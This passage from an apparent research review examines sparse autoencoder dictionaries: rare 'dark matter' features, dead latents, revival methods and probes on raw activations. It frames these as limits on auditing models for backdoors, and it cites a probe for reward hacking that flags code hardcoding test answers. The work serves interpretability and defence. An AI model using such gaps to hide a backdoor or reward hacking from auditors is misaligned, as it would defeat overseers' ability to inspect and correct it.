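In July 2024, Olah argued in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* that most of a model's features may be too rare for researchers to find. Olah's coffee-shop comparison suggests there are a hundred times more features. By the frequency rule, a dictionary would need more than a billion alive latents to cover them. Olah also noted that Claude could identify Chris Olah, though the dictionary was far from having a latent for that name. The model might also have many features that each help it recall one memorized passage, and those would be even rarer.

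Olah called these rare features a kind of dark matter, because they could be the vast majority of features yet be effectively invisible. Without a major breakthrough, it may be impossible to find features below some frequency. Olah considered them less important individually because they are uncommon. That is reasonable if the goal is to explain most of what a model does, but a backdoor can be important even if it is rarely active.

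The total number of features is unknown. Commenters on the post *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* made rough estimates for a model with 70 billion parameters. One assumed that the number of things a model can store grows with the square of its activation width, which gave about 67 million features. Another assumed that the model stores about 6 billion bits and that each feature takes up 12 bits, which gave 500 million. Both estimates are smaller than Olah's argument implies, but even 67 million is more than five times the number of alive latents in Anthropic's largest dictionary.

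Olah also raised the main objection to this pessimism, which is that someone might find a dictionary learning method that is orders of magnitude more efficient. Olah thought this very uncertain but not out of the question. In synthetic experiments by Choi and colleagues, a slower way of choosing latent activations recovered rare features that standard autoencoders missed, which gives the objection some support.

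A better method could train each latent with less compute, or use fewer latents for fine distinctions between common concepts. But a complete list of a billion features would still need a billion entries, and no method can learn a feature from text that doesn't contain it. An auditor may be better off looking for a way to find the small fraction of features that matter than trying to list them all.

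### How far to trust the survey

The rule is based on three dictionaries of one design, trained on one layer of one model. They had between about 1 million and 12 million alive latents, so applying the rule to a billion alive latents means extrapolating about 80 times beyond the data. The concepts were also named by ordinary nouns that are easy to count, and even these counts had some errors, such as including the verb "lead" in a search for the element.

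A bigger problem for safety work is that the survey cannot separate a concept's frequency in Claude's training data from its frequency in the dictionaries' data. A commenter on the reader's post reported that a dictionary trained only on chess data learned only latents about chess. The underlying model had also been fine-tuned on chess, so this result doesn't show which data matters. If a backdoor is common in the model's data and absent from the dictionary's, the rule gives opposite predictions depending on which frequency is used.

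What it means for a dictionary to "have" a concept is also debatable. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* points out that the Golden Gate Bridge latent mostly fires weakly, on text rated irrelevant to the bridge by Anthropic's own automated method. Templeton and colleagues had already argued that strong activations, which do track the bridge, have the most influence on the model's behaviour. Still, an auditor using this latent to detect the bridge would have to accept many false alarms or set a high threshold that misses some real cases.

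The opposite error, a latent that stays off when its concept is present, is harder to measure. For the July 2024 update, Anthropic's researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet search 160,000 passages of 128 tokens each, about 20 million tokens in total, for four concepts. The passages didn't contain enough mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge to test its latent. Checking even a known latent takes a lot of text if its concept is much rarer than the bridge.

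Larger dictionaries also have an unfair advantage in some tests, because they have more latents that might match a concept by chance. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) measured this on image models in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*. They trained dictionaries with 128 to 4,096 latents and matched the latents to labels people gave to photographs, such as the pattern on a bird's breast. Matching scores also rose with size for dictionaries with random, untrained weights.

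After Klotz and colleagues subtracted this baseline, the best size for matching the bird labels varied from 256 latents for one design to 4,096 for another. On photographs of everyday scenes, scores mostly kept rising with size or levelled off. They then used pairs of images that differed in a single attribute to test whether the matched latents responded to the change. Larger TopK dictionaries often did worse on this test even when their matching scores had improved. Medium-sized dictionaries gave the best balance. On the bird labels, every design scored well below linear probes.

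The Claude survey had no untrained baseline, so chance matches could have helped its larger dictionaries, but they probably can't explain much of the result. A latent had to be among the five most active and have an explanation that named the concept, which is much less likely to happen by chance than a statistical match. It is also not obvious why chance would put the cutoff near $1/N$ in all three dictionaries. The more useful lesson from Klotz and colleagues is that a latent's match with a label can improve while its response to the labelled attribute gets worse.

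### New latents and split ones

Some latents in a larger dictionary divide up concepts that a smaller one already had, which researchers call feature splitting. In the Claude survey, the smallest dictionary's one San Francisco latent split into two in the middle dictionary and eleven in the largest. Other latents covered new concepts, such as a group about earthquakes in the two larger dictionaries. Nothing near the matching place in the smallest dictionary seemed related.

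*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* raises the concern that larger dictionaries might also lose concepts. It compares the lists of safety-relevant latents that Anthropic published for its smallest and largest dictionaries. Only 7 of the 22 latents from the smaller dictionary had a related entry in the larger one's list. Those 7 included biological weapons and terrorist attacks, while phishing and the steps involved in building a nuclear weapon were among those that didn't recur.

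This is weak evidence, because the lists were only selections. A commenter made the same objection, and was 80% confident they could find at least some of the missing latents if they had access to Anthropic's full browser. Some of the seven matches were also loose, such as one that paired a latent for things that seem benign but are dangerous with a latent for people who deceive others. A proper test would compare the latents themselves.

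Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, made such a comparison with a method they call stitching. They took a latent from a larger dictionary, added it to a smaller one and measured the reconstruction error. If the error fell, the latent carried information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If it rose, the smaller dictionary already represented that information and was now counting it twice. The outcome depended mostly on whether the smaller dictionary had a latent pointing in a similar direction, so they used a cosine similarity of 0.7 as the dividing line. (A cosine similarity of 1 means that two directions are identical, and 0 that they are at right angles.)

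In a comparison of two dictionaries for GPT-2 Small, an old and very small language model, 657 of the larger dictionary's 1,536 latents had no close match among the smaller dictionary's 768. One of these 657 latents fired on the phrase "make sure". On tokens where it was active, the smaller dictionary's error was 0.59 higher than elsewhere, while the larger dictionary's was 0.29 higher. This suggests that the smaller dictionary was missing the phrase rather than representing it with other latents.

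Adding all 657 latents to the smaller dictionary reduced its error by almost 10%, while switching to the larger dictionary reduced it by 18%. So roughly half of the benefit of doubling the size came from new information, and the rest from finer or more efficient versions of what the smaller dictionary already contained. Leask and colleagues found both kinds of latent in larger dictionaries too, including two from Gemma Scope, but did not test any with millions of latents.

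Even a latent with no close match in a smaller dictionary may not represent a new concept. Leask and colleagues give the example of a model that represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary can use six latents, one for each colour and shape. A larger one can use nine, one for each combination, and then needs only one active latent for a blue square instead of two. The sparsity penalty favours the nine latents, even though they add no information.

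To see how common this is, they trained a second sparse autoencoder on the 49,152 decoder directions of a GPT-2 dictionary. It approximated each direction using about four of 2,304 more basic ones, and explained 55% of the variance. For example, the latent for Albert Einstein broke down into directions for science, fame, Germany, space, electricity and words starting with a capital E. The basic directions resembled the latents of an ordinary dictionary of about the same size.

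The number of latents therefore overstates the number of concepts. A larger dictionary may well have a latent for an uncommon combination of common things before it has one for a rare concept with its own direction. Either latent would count as a success in the survey of Claude if its explanation correctly named the combination or concept.

### Different runs find different latents

Two dictionaries can learn mostly different latents even when they differ only in the seed, the number that determines their random starting values. If dictionaries found the model's true features, changing the seed should make little difference. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of TopK dictionaries with different seeds. They matched the latents in each pair as closely as possible, and counted a latent as shared if its encoder and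 decoder vectors both had a similarity of at least 0.7 with those of the same partner. For Pythia 160M, a small model, two dictionaries of about 33,000 latents shared 42% of them. For Llama 3 8B, two dictionaries of 131,000 latents shared 30%.

Even among nine dictionaries trained on Pythia with different random seeds, about 35% of the latents in a given dictionary appeared in none of the other eight. Many of these latents were interpretable. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases and had no counterpart in the other dictionary that Paulo and Belrose compared it with. The latents that fired least often were the least likely to be shared, though some unshared latents fired often. Larger dictionaries overlapped less, while longer training increased the overlap.

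Other studies give higher figures, partly because they measure different things. Leask and colleagues found that 94% of latents had a close match in another dictionary of the same size, but they used ReLU dictionaries with an L1 penalty, which Paulo and Belrose found to be more stable than TopK. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that the pessimism is overdone, and report a consistency of about 0.80 for TopK dictionaries on language-model activations. That figure is an average similarity, so many latents could still have no close match. Song and colleagues also found that consistency depends on how frequent a feature is.

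*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) ran the largest of these experiments. It trained 96 dictionaries on GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents, and calculated how often each latent reappeared across runs. The average was about 75%, but few latents were near that. Most reappeared in nearly every run, and a smaller group reappeared in almost none.

The unstable latents fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for the stable ones. They tended to respond to word fragments, capital letters and punctuation. Removing them had little effect on the reconstruction or the model's predictions, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many to make up for their lower frequency. As a group, the unstable latents covered much the same part of the activation space in every run, but the dictionaries seem to have divided it up differently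 each time.

This is fairly good for reconstruction, because the information is present however a run divides it, but it is less helpful for an auditor, who needs a recognizable entry. The small effect on predictions is not very reassuring either, because it is an average over ordinary text, where a backdoor latent would almost never fire. Also, 0.18% of tokens is about one in 550, which is far more common than the one-in-12-million concepts at the limit of what Anthropic's largest dictionary covers.

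Chance may partly explain why the frequency cutoff in the Claude survey is gradual. If so, an auditor could find more features by training several dictionaries and pooling their latents. If a feature has a 50% chance of getting a latent in each independent run, pooling five runs would capture it 97% of the time. But if the chance is 1%, pooling a hundred runs would still miss it 37% of the time, so pooling mostly helps with features near the cutoff.

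Gerasimov and colleagues pooled latents from several runs and kept those that reappeared most often. This gave a more reproducible dictionary with nearly the same reconstruction quality. The discarded latents fire less often, so an auditor looking for rare features would want to keep them too.

### Public dictionaries in 2026

The dictionaries available to outside researchers are much smaller than Anthropic's largest from 2024. The largest recent ones are in Gemma Scope 2, which Google DeepMind (2025) released in December 2025 for its Gemma 3 models. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes dictionaries with about 16,000 to 1 million latents. The million-latent versions cover only four layers of each model, at one of the three places in a layer where the team trained dictionaries. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* recommends versions with 262,000 latents to most people looking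 for features connected to a behaviour.

*Qwen-Scope* offers 32,000 to 128,000 latents per layer. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds dictionaries for instruction-tuned Qwen3 models, with 16,000 or 65,000 latents each. The "millions" in its title is presumably the total across the dictionaries for many layers.

If the frequency rule holds for these models, a million-latent dictionary has an even chance of including a concept that appears about once in a million tokens, provided that nearly all its latents are alive. At the recommended size, the concept would have to appear about once in 260,000 tokens to have the same chance. Chemical elements and large cities should often appear that often, but most specialised technical knowledge probably won't.

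Nobody appears to have retested the rule on another model. The closest work, by Michaud and colleagues, is theoretical. The simplest version of their theory agrees with the survey. In another version, many latents represent the same common curved features, so the rule would overestimate how well a dictionary covers rare concepts.

Gemma Scope 2 would be a good place to repeat the survey and test whether the rule applies beyond Claude 3 Sonnet, since it has four sizes of dictionary for the same layers and several seeds for one of the settings. This wouldn't show whether the model's training data or the dictionary's matters, because these dictionaries also trained on text from the same distribution as the model's. The two Qwen collections use different text from each other, one Qwen's private training data and the other a public educational dataset, but they cover different versions of the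 models. A clean test would be to train several dictionaries on one model and vary how often the chosen concepts appear in each dictionary's data.

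## Dead latents and the difficulty of telling them from rare ones

About 22 million of the 34 million latents in the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary did not fire on any of the 10 million tokens Templeton and colleagues tested them on. Most of these latents probably do nothing. But a latent for a rare trigger would usually not fire on a sample of that size either, and some training methods reset latents that go a long time without firing.

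### How a latent dies

Each latent starts training with a random direction. If that direction matches no feature, the latent makes the reconstruction worse whenever it fires and also adds to the sparsity penalty, so the gradient pushes its activation down. It then fires on fewer tokens, each of which pushes it down again, until no token activates it. The ReLU then outputs zero on every token, so the latent's own weights receive no gradient, and only a change elsewhere in the autoencoder can make it fire again.

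A TopK autoencoder has no sparsity penalty, but a latent can still die by never being among the *k* most active on any token.

### The ultralow density cluster

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues found many latents that were nearly dead. The firing frequencies in one of their dictionaries had two peaks, at about one token in 100,000 and one in 10 million. Almost all the latents in the more frequent group were interpretable, but almost none of those in the rarer group were. They named the rarer group the "ultralow density cluster" and found that more of its latents died with longer training.

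Neel Nanda replicated this on another small model in *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic’s Dictionary Learning Paper*. About 60% of the 16,384 latents fired on fewer than one token in 10,000. Their encoder vectors were nearly identical (97.5% had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with their average), but their decoder vectors pointed in many different directions. On one input, 95% of these latents fired together. Real rare features are unlikely to all occur on the same token, so most of these latents probably didn't represent real features.

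In February 2024, Anthropic proposed an explanation for the shared direction. Some of the model's neurons are weakly active across the whole dataset, so the encoder receives a steady input from them. Encoder weights of the opposite sign on those neurons lower a latent's activation on every token. Training pushes down the activations of all latents that never learned a useful direction, so they converge on the same weights. Anthropic concluded that the L1 penalty was killing latents before they could learn to represent anything.

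A commenter on Nanda's post suggested why these latents were not fully dead. A latent's weights change only when it fires, so a latent that fires less often dies more slowly. Training can end while many useless latents still fire once in a million tokens, as often as latents for rare features.

### How much of a dictionary dies

As the Claude dictionaries grew, the share of dead latents rose from about 2% to 35% to 65%, so much of the larger dictionaries' extra size went unused. The largest has 32 times as many latents as the smallest but only about 11 times as many alive ones. Going from 4 million to 34 million latents therefore lowered the frequency cutoff by a factor of about 4.3 instead of 8.

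### Dead, or only rare?

If a latent fires on each token with probability $q$, independently of the other tokens, the chance that it stays silent for $T$ tokens is

$$(1-q)^T\approx e^{-qT}$$

The table applies this to three published windows. Ghost gradients, a method for reviving latents, used 2 million tokens, Templeton and colleagues used 10 million, and Bricken and colleagues used about 102 million for their resets.

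| Firing frequency | Silent for 2 million tokens | Silent for 10 million | Silent for 102 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | 14% | below 0.01% | below 0.01% |
| 1 in 10 million | 82% | 37% | below 0.01% |
| 1 in 100 million | 98% | 90% | 36% |
| 1 in 1 billion | 99.8% | 99% | 90% |

A working latent that fires once in 100 million tokens would count as dead 90% of the time in the Claude test. If a latent doesn't fire in 10 million tokens, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that it fires less often than about once in 3.3 million tokens. Detecting the one-in-100-million latent with 95% probability requires a sample of 300 million tokens, and a sample of any size will miss a latent if it doesn't contain the latent's trigger.

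Dead and rare latents are even harder to tell apart in real text, because mentions of a subject come in bursts. If a latent fires on ten tokens each time its subject comes up, and on one token in 10 million overall, the subject comes up only once in 100 million tokens. The chance that the latent never fires in a sample of 10 million tokens is then 90% rather than 37%.

The concepts at the limit of the largest Claude dictionary occur about once in 12 million tokens. A latent that fired exactly that often would have a 43% chance of counting as dead. Latents also fire weakly on related text, so the true chance is probably lower. Some of the 22 million silent latents may therefore work, but nobody seems to have published a count on a larger sample.

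A latent that fires very rarely need not represent a rare feature. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that many of the dead latents in their synthetic experiments did fire, but extremely rarely. The rarest feature in that data occurs about 500 times in a million samples, so a latent that is silent for a million samples cannot be a working detector for any of the features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest that training had settled into a poor solution. However, *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (2025) reports no correlation between how often latents fired and how interpretable they were. One of the clearest latents, for a raised hemidiaphragm, fired on only 159 of 500,000 samples.

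A latent's weights may be more informative than its firing frequency. Bricken and colleagues could separate the ultralow cluster from the useful latents by combining frequency with the latent's bias and the match between its encoder and decoder vectors. A useful latent should detect roughly the direction it adds to the reconstruction, but in the ultralow cluster the two vectors mostly didn't match. An auditor could check silent latents this way without knowing the trigger. However, many newer dictionaries initialize each latent's two vectors to be parallel, so a latent that has never received a gradient would also pass. The check also seems untested on latents known to represent rare features.

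### Resampling

Bricken and colleagues revived dead latents by resampling, which means giving them new weights during training. They did this four times, at steps 25,000, 50,000, 75,000 and 100,000:

1. They found the latents that had not fired in the previous 12,500 steps, or about 102 million tokens.
2. They computed the autoencoder's loss on 819,200 random inputs.
3. For each dead latent, they picked one of these inputs, with a probability proportional to the square of its loss.
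4. They pointed the latent's decoder vector at that input and gave it a short encoder vector in the same direction, so that it would fire only weakly and on similar inputs.

This resampling lowered the loss and produced more interpretable latents than random resets or no resets. Squaring the loss favours badly reconstructed inputs, which should help rare features, but only if they appear in the sample. A one-in-a-million feature has a 56% chance of appearing among 819,200 inputs, and a one-in-100-million feature has a 0.8% chance. Each resampled latent also starts as a copy of a whole activation, which contains many other features. Bricken and colleagues did not report whether resampled latents ended up representing rarer features than other latents did.

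Resampling can also destroy a working latent. One that fires once in 100 million tokens has a 36% chance of not firing before any given check, so it has only a 17% chance of passing all four without being reset. This recipe limits the damage because the last check comes a tenth of the way through training, leaving about 7 billion tokens to learn the feature again. Nanda's harsher version reset all latents that fired on fewer than one token in 100,000, and did so every 120 million tokens. A working latent for a one-in-a-million feature would fire about 120 times between checks and still be reset at every one. Nanda acknowledged that this stopped the dictionary from learning very rare features.

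Pruning deletes silent latents after training, so whatever they had learned cannot be relearned. If an auditor prunes using 10 million tokens of ordinary text, a latent for a trigger that occurs once in 100 million tokens has a 90% chance of being deleted. If the trigger never occurs in that text and nothing else activates the latent, it is certain to be deleted. Dead latents take up storage but do little other harm, so an auditor looking for backdoors should keep them.

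### Ghost gradients

In January 2024, Anthropic reported that more than half the latents in a very large dictionary could die even with resampling, and introduced ghost gradients as a replacement. The method runs the autoencoder a second time using only the latents that have not activated for 2 million tokens, with an exponential function in place of the ReLU so that every dead latent has a positive output and a gradient. It then scales their combined output to half the length of the reconstruction error and adds a loss for the difference between the two. This pulls dead latents towards whatever the rest of the dictionary fails to reconstruct.

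The method often left no dead latents, and its dictionaries were at least as good as resampled ones with the same number of alive latents, but it roughly doubled the computation.

In February, Anthropic reported that a bug had applied ghost gradients to every latent at the start of training, and that fixing it made the loss worse. Ghost gradients had helped a lot on one-layer models but made little difference on larger ones. By March, after other fixes to the training process, Anthropic no longer saw meaningful gains from several of its earlier improvements. In April, it described a training recipe that used neither resampling nor ghost gradients, and less than 1% of latents died. The recipe started each encoder vector equal to its decoder vector and introduced the sparsity penalty gradually over the first 5% of training, which plausibly gave latents time to learn a direction.

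The share of dead latents was higher for Claude 3 Sonnet. Templeton and colleagues based their training on the April recipe, but 35% of the latents in their 4-million-latent dictionary were dead.

Anthropic judged these methods by the training loss, and looked for changes that lowered it by at least 1%. That test is reasonable for general use but barely detects rare features. A thousand new latents, each for a one-in-a-million feature, would improve the reconstruction of at most one token in 1,000. So the revived latents may have learned rare features even though the loss did not improve.

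### The auxiliary loss

The most widely used remedy today comes from OpenAI. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, added a term known as AuxK to the loss of a TopK autoencoder. Training flags latents that have been silent for about 10 million tokens. On each token, the 512 flagged latents with the highest activations try to reconstruct the main dictionary's error, $\mathbf{e}=\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}$. If $\hat{\mathbf{e}}$ is their reconstruction, the full loss is

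$$\lVert\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\rVert^2+\alpha\,\lVert\mathbf{e}-\hat{\mathbf{e}}\rVert^2$$

with $\alpha$ usually set to 1/32. The extra term adds only about 10% to the computation. Gao and colleagues also started each encoder vector parallel to its decoder vector. Without either measure, up to 90% of latents died in their tests on GPT-2. With both, only 7% died in a dictionary of 16 million latents for GPT-4. That leaves about 15 million alive, more than in Anthropic's largest dictionary, which is twice the size.

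AuxK still works well in recent dictionaries. In *Explanations that Transfer* (2026), a study of medical search, AuxK cut dead latents from about 2,700 of 9,216 to 38.

The loss term does not help latents that fire too rarely to be useful but often enough to avoid being flagged as dead. *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) proposes a similar loss for these latents.

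AuxK is gentler than resampling because it does not erase a flagged latent's weights, but it could still damage a latent for a rare feature. With Gao and colleagues' usual batches of 131,072 tokens, a latent that fires once in 100 million tokens goes about 760 steps between firings and is flagged as dead for all but the first 76. While it is flagged, the auxiliary loss can train it to reconstruct errors on unrelated tokens. Nobody appears to have measured whether this happens.

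### Keeping latents alive from the start

In January 2025, Anthropic described two further changes for JumpReLU dictionaries. The first sets each latent's bias before training so that the latent fires on a share $10{,}000/m$ of tokens, where $m$ is the number of latents. In a dictionary of 34 million latents, that is about one token in 3,400, so every latent gets plenty of gradient early on. The second adds a tiny penalty whenever a latent does not fire, which pushes it back up towards its threshold. Anthropic found this extremely helpful but did not report what share of latents were dead.

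The penalty could help or hurt latents for rare features. A latent for a very rare feature should stay inactive on almost every token, but the penalty pushes it toward firing each time. Over 100 million tokens, those pushes could add up until the latent fires on other text. But the penalty also keeps the latent from getting stuck inactive, so it can still learn when the feature does appear.

Some latents are dead before training even begins. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, trace this to activations whose mean, $\boldsymbol{\mu}$, is large compared with their variation. The input to a latent splits into a constant part and a part that depends on the token:

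$$\mathbf{w}_i\cdot\mathbf{x}=\mathbf{w}_i\cdot\boldsymbol{\mu}+\mathbf{w}_i\cdot(\mathbf{x}-\boldsymbol{\mu})$$

If the constant part is negative enough, no token can activate the latent. Let $\gamma$ be the length of the mean divided by the length of the vector of standard deviations. On a test of 100,000 samples, the predicted share of latents that start dead in this way is $\Phi(-4.26/\gamma)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The share is almost zero when $\gamma$ is 1 and about a third when $\gamma$ is 10. AuxK cannot revive these latents, because it also applies a ReLU to them. Subtracting the mean before training fixes the problem, and in one layer of the protein model ESM3 it reduced the share of latents dead at the start from 83% to nearly zero.

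Language models mostly have a low $\gamma$, and Simon and colleagues were able to train dictionaries with no dead latents on every language model they tried. A large mean also can't explain why the share of dead latents in Claude's dictionaries rose with dictionary size, since all three used the same layer and therefore had the same mean.

### What revived latents learn

Ghost gradients and AuxK both train dead latents on the average reconstruction error, so revived latents, like any others, should mostly reduce the remaining error on common features.

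The best evidence that preventing latents from dying yields new concepts comes from Simon and colleagues' work on ESM3. With 8,192 latents, the ordinary dictionary had good detectors for 73 of 187 known biological concepts and the mean-centred one for 127. A mean-centred dictionary with only 2,048 latents had them for 100. Simon and colleagues do not break down the gains by how common the concepts are, and results on proteins may not hold for text.

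A dictionary can have few dead latents and still not have found the right features. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026) compared several designs at SynthSAEBench's standard settings. The ReLU dictionaries had no dead latents, but the average similarity between their directions and the true ones was only about 0.60, compared with about 0.73 for the BatchTopK dictionaries, which had 39 to 49 dead latents.

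Vafaii and colleagues also come closest to testing revival on rare features. When the autoencoder had as many latents as there were features, training recipes that used resampling or stronger revival recovered more of the rarest features. Those recipes also changed the sparsity and the learning-rate schedule, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from revival.

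## What the dictionary leaves out: comparisons with probes on raw activations

When a concept has no latent of its own, information about it may be spread over several other latents or left in the reconstruction error. Researchers who have labeled examples of the concept can find out which by training separate classifiers on the latents, the raw activations and the error, and comparing the results.

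### How the comparison works

A linear probe gives each activation vector $\mathbf{x}$ a score, $\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x}$, where training on labelled examples sets the weights $\mathbf{w}$. Every activation is the sum of its reconstruction and the error $\mathbf{e}$, so the score splits exactly into parts:

$$\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x}=\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{b}+\sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{d}_i)+\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{e}$$

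The first term is the same for every token, the sum comes from the latents, and the last term comes from the error.

Suppose a probe on raw activations detects a concept well. If a single latent detects it equally well, the dictionary has an entry for the concept. If only a combination of latents can, the dictionary preserves the information but has no single latent for it. If a probe trained on the whole reconstruction does badly, the dictionary has lost the information.

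A classifier on the latents can also beat one on the raw activations. The latents cannot contain information that the activations lack, but the encoder's thresholds can make the information in the activations easier for a linear classifier to use.

A probe can predict a label accurately even if the model has no matching feature, because the probe may combine many features that correlate with the label. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis et al., 2026) studied a probe for whether Gemma 2 9B was reading a true statement. Removing the 16 latents most aligned with the probe changed the model's true-or-false answer on about 6% of statements, compared with about 12% for 16 latents that both aligned with the probe and strongly influenced the output. Some of what a probe picks up therefore has little effect on the model's behaviour, and a dictionary that has no latent for it has not necessarily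 missed a feature.

Most of these studies report the area under the curve, or AUC. This is the chance that a classifier gives a random positive example a higher score than a random negative one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect classifier scores 1.

### Anthropic's harmful-biology classifiers

*Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, by Bricken, Marcus and colleagues (October 2024), reports preliminary work on detecting prompts that ask for harmful information about biological weapons. They trained classifiers on synthetic prompts, then tested them on other synthetic sets and on a set written by people. They used an 18-layer research model and Claude 3 Sonnet, with a dictionary of 1 million latents for Sonnet.

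The classifier can use only the prompt's last token, or it can combine all the tokens by max-pooling, which takes each latent's highest activation anywhere in the prompt. With max-pooling, the latents did about as well as raw activations on the synthetic prompts, or slightly better.

Adding extra biology text to the dictionary's training data improved the latent-based classifier on every test set except the human-written one. The classifier also did better when its prompts had the same conversation tags as the text used to train the model and the dictionary.

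Latents did best on synthetic prompts that the researchers had translated into languages such as Korean and Hebrew or encoded in formats such as base64. The latent-based classifier had an AUC of 0.96, against 0.90 for raw activations, so it misranked 4% of positive-negative pairs instead of 10%. But 90% of this dictionary's training data was biology, so the result doesn't show that a general-purpose dictionary would do as well.

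On the human-written prompts, using the last token worked better than max-pooling, and in Claude, raw activations slightly beat latents. Bricken, Marcus and colleagues suggest that max-pooling may overfit to the synthetic data, because it gives the classifier about 100 times as many active latents per prompt. The synthetic data also contained misleading patterns. For example, one latent fired on instructions about academic formatting, and the classifier learned to treat it as a sign of harmlessness. The dictionary brought no benefit on the human-written set, which is probably the better guide to real use.

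Most surprisingly, a classifier trained only on the reconstruction error did about as well as those trained on latents or raw activations. Where latents did worse than raw activations, adding the error classifier's output closed the gap.

Bricken, Marcus and colleagues suggested, but did not test, that a linear classifier might work well on the error even if the dictionary had missed no biology features. Because the sparsity penalty shrinks latent activations, part of each feature stays in the error even when its latent fires. The error would then contain a faint copy of features that the dictionary already has, and a linear classifier can make up for a faint signal by using larger weights.

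### How much of the error comes from missing features

The linear map that Engels and Smith used to predict the error can pick up missing features without labels. If a dictionary lacks a latent for a feature with unit direction $\mathbf{d}$, the error should contain the feature's contribution, which is roughly $(\mathbf{d}\cdot\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}$ if other features overlap little with it. That expression is linear in $\mathbf{x}$, so the map can learn it. Errors caused by a latent threshold that is too high or too low are not linear in $\mathbf{x}$, so the map will mostly fail to predict them.

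The map explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the dictionary. It explained a smaller share for larger dictionaries and for those with more active latents per token, as we would expect if these dictionaries missed fewer features.

Engels and Smith measured a cosine similarity of about 0.5 between the predicted error and the activation. Shrinkage would also make the error predictable, but shrinkage alone would make the two point in nearly the same direction, with a similarity close to 1. Their JumpReLU and TopK dictionaries shrink activations less than dictionaries trained with an L1 penalty do, so shrinkage could still explain Anthropic's result.

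Larger dictionaries mostly did badly on the same tokens as smaller ones. In the middle layers, the unpredictable part of the error stayed about the same size as dictionaries grew, when the number of active latents was held constant. Engels and Smith also trained new dictionaries on each part of the error. The dictionary for the predictable part left 54% of the variance unexplained, compared with 59% for the unpredictable part, and its latents were about 5 percentage points more interpretable. These differences are too modest for us to treat one part as missing features and the other as noise.

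Dictionaries trained on a single subject give some support to the missing-feature explanation. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, trained dictionaries on medical text and found that their errors were smaller and less linearly predictable than those of general-purpose dictionaries. *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting* (2025) trains a second dictionary on what the first one fails to reconstruct in a chosen subject.

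Engels and Smith's figures provide little evidence about very rare features, however. They used about 247,000 tokens of ordinary text, and a feature that occurs once in a million tokens has only a 22% chance of appearing in a sample that size. Even if it appeared, it would hardly affect the average. The predictable error they measured must come mostly from things that are fairly common in ordinary text but that the dictionaries failed to learn.

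A probe can measure how much information about a particular concept a dictionary loses. Tiwari and colleagues took an existing probe for reward hacking in Qwen3-8B, which detects code that passes the visible tests by hardcoding their answers. They split its score between the reconstruction and the error of a Qwen-Scope dictionary. The reconstruction accounted for 26% of the probe's margin, which is the gap between its scores for code that hardcodes answers and code that doesn't, and the error accounted for the other 74%.

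That is far more than shrinkage would normally cause, since Engels and Smith found that the reconstructions they studied were only about 10% shorter than the original activations. Removing the 50 latents that contributed most to the reward-hacking probe changed 33% of its predictions on the reconstruction but only 2% on the raw activations. An auditor who studied only the latents would have missed most of what the probe was using. However, these results come from one probe at one layer, and a probe trained from scratch on the reconstruction might recover more of the signal.

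### Google DeepMind's test of harmful intent

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran that kind of test in 2025. They trained probes to detect harmful intent in user prompts to Gemma 2 9B, even when the wording disguised it. They had expected latents to do better on unfamiliar prompts, because a classifier that uses a few meaningful latents should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns. So they also tested the probes on 3,850 prompts from different sources, with kinds of disguise not in the training set.

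Linear probes on raw activations had an AUC above 0.999 even on the unfamiliar prompts. No single latent could fit even the training set well. A combination of about 20 latents could, but it did noticeably worse on the unfamiliar prompts, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted.

Probes trained on the whole reconstruction also lost accuracy. The loss was about 0.002 on familiar test prompts but 0.048 on unfamiliar ones, where the share of wrongly ranked pairs rose from under 0.1% to about 5%. Testing only on familiar prompts would have made the reconstruction look almost lossless. The reconstruction seems to have kept enough information to separate the two kinds of prompt in the training set, but lost some of the information that still works when the wording changes.

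The original dictionaries were trained on ordinary text, so the team fine-tuned them on conversations. This closed about half the gap between probes on latents and probes on raw activations, but the loss from using the reconstruction on unfamiliar prompts fell only from 0.048 to 0.039. Fine-tuning therefore helped the latents represent the concept but recovered little of the lost information. Training a dictionary from scratch on conversations, resetting some latents and adding the probe's training prompts made no clear difference, though the results were noisy.

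The researchers considered several possible explanations and guessed that several of them were true. Important directions may be missing from the dictionary, or the dictionary may have the relevant concepts but represent them poorly. It may also represent misleading patterns as well as it represents the real signal, so that training a sparse probe would not favor the signal. Or harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect dictionary would have no small set of latents for it. Only the first explanation involves missing features, so the result is stronger evidence against using dictionaries as detectors than for gaps in the dictionary. The team decided to lower the priority of basic research on sparse autoencoders, citing this result and similar ones from other groups.

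### A test on 113 datasets

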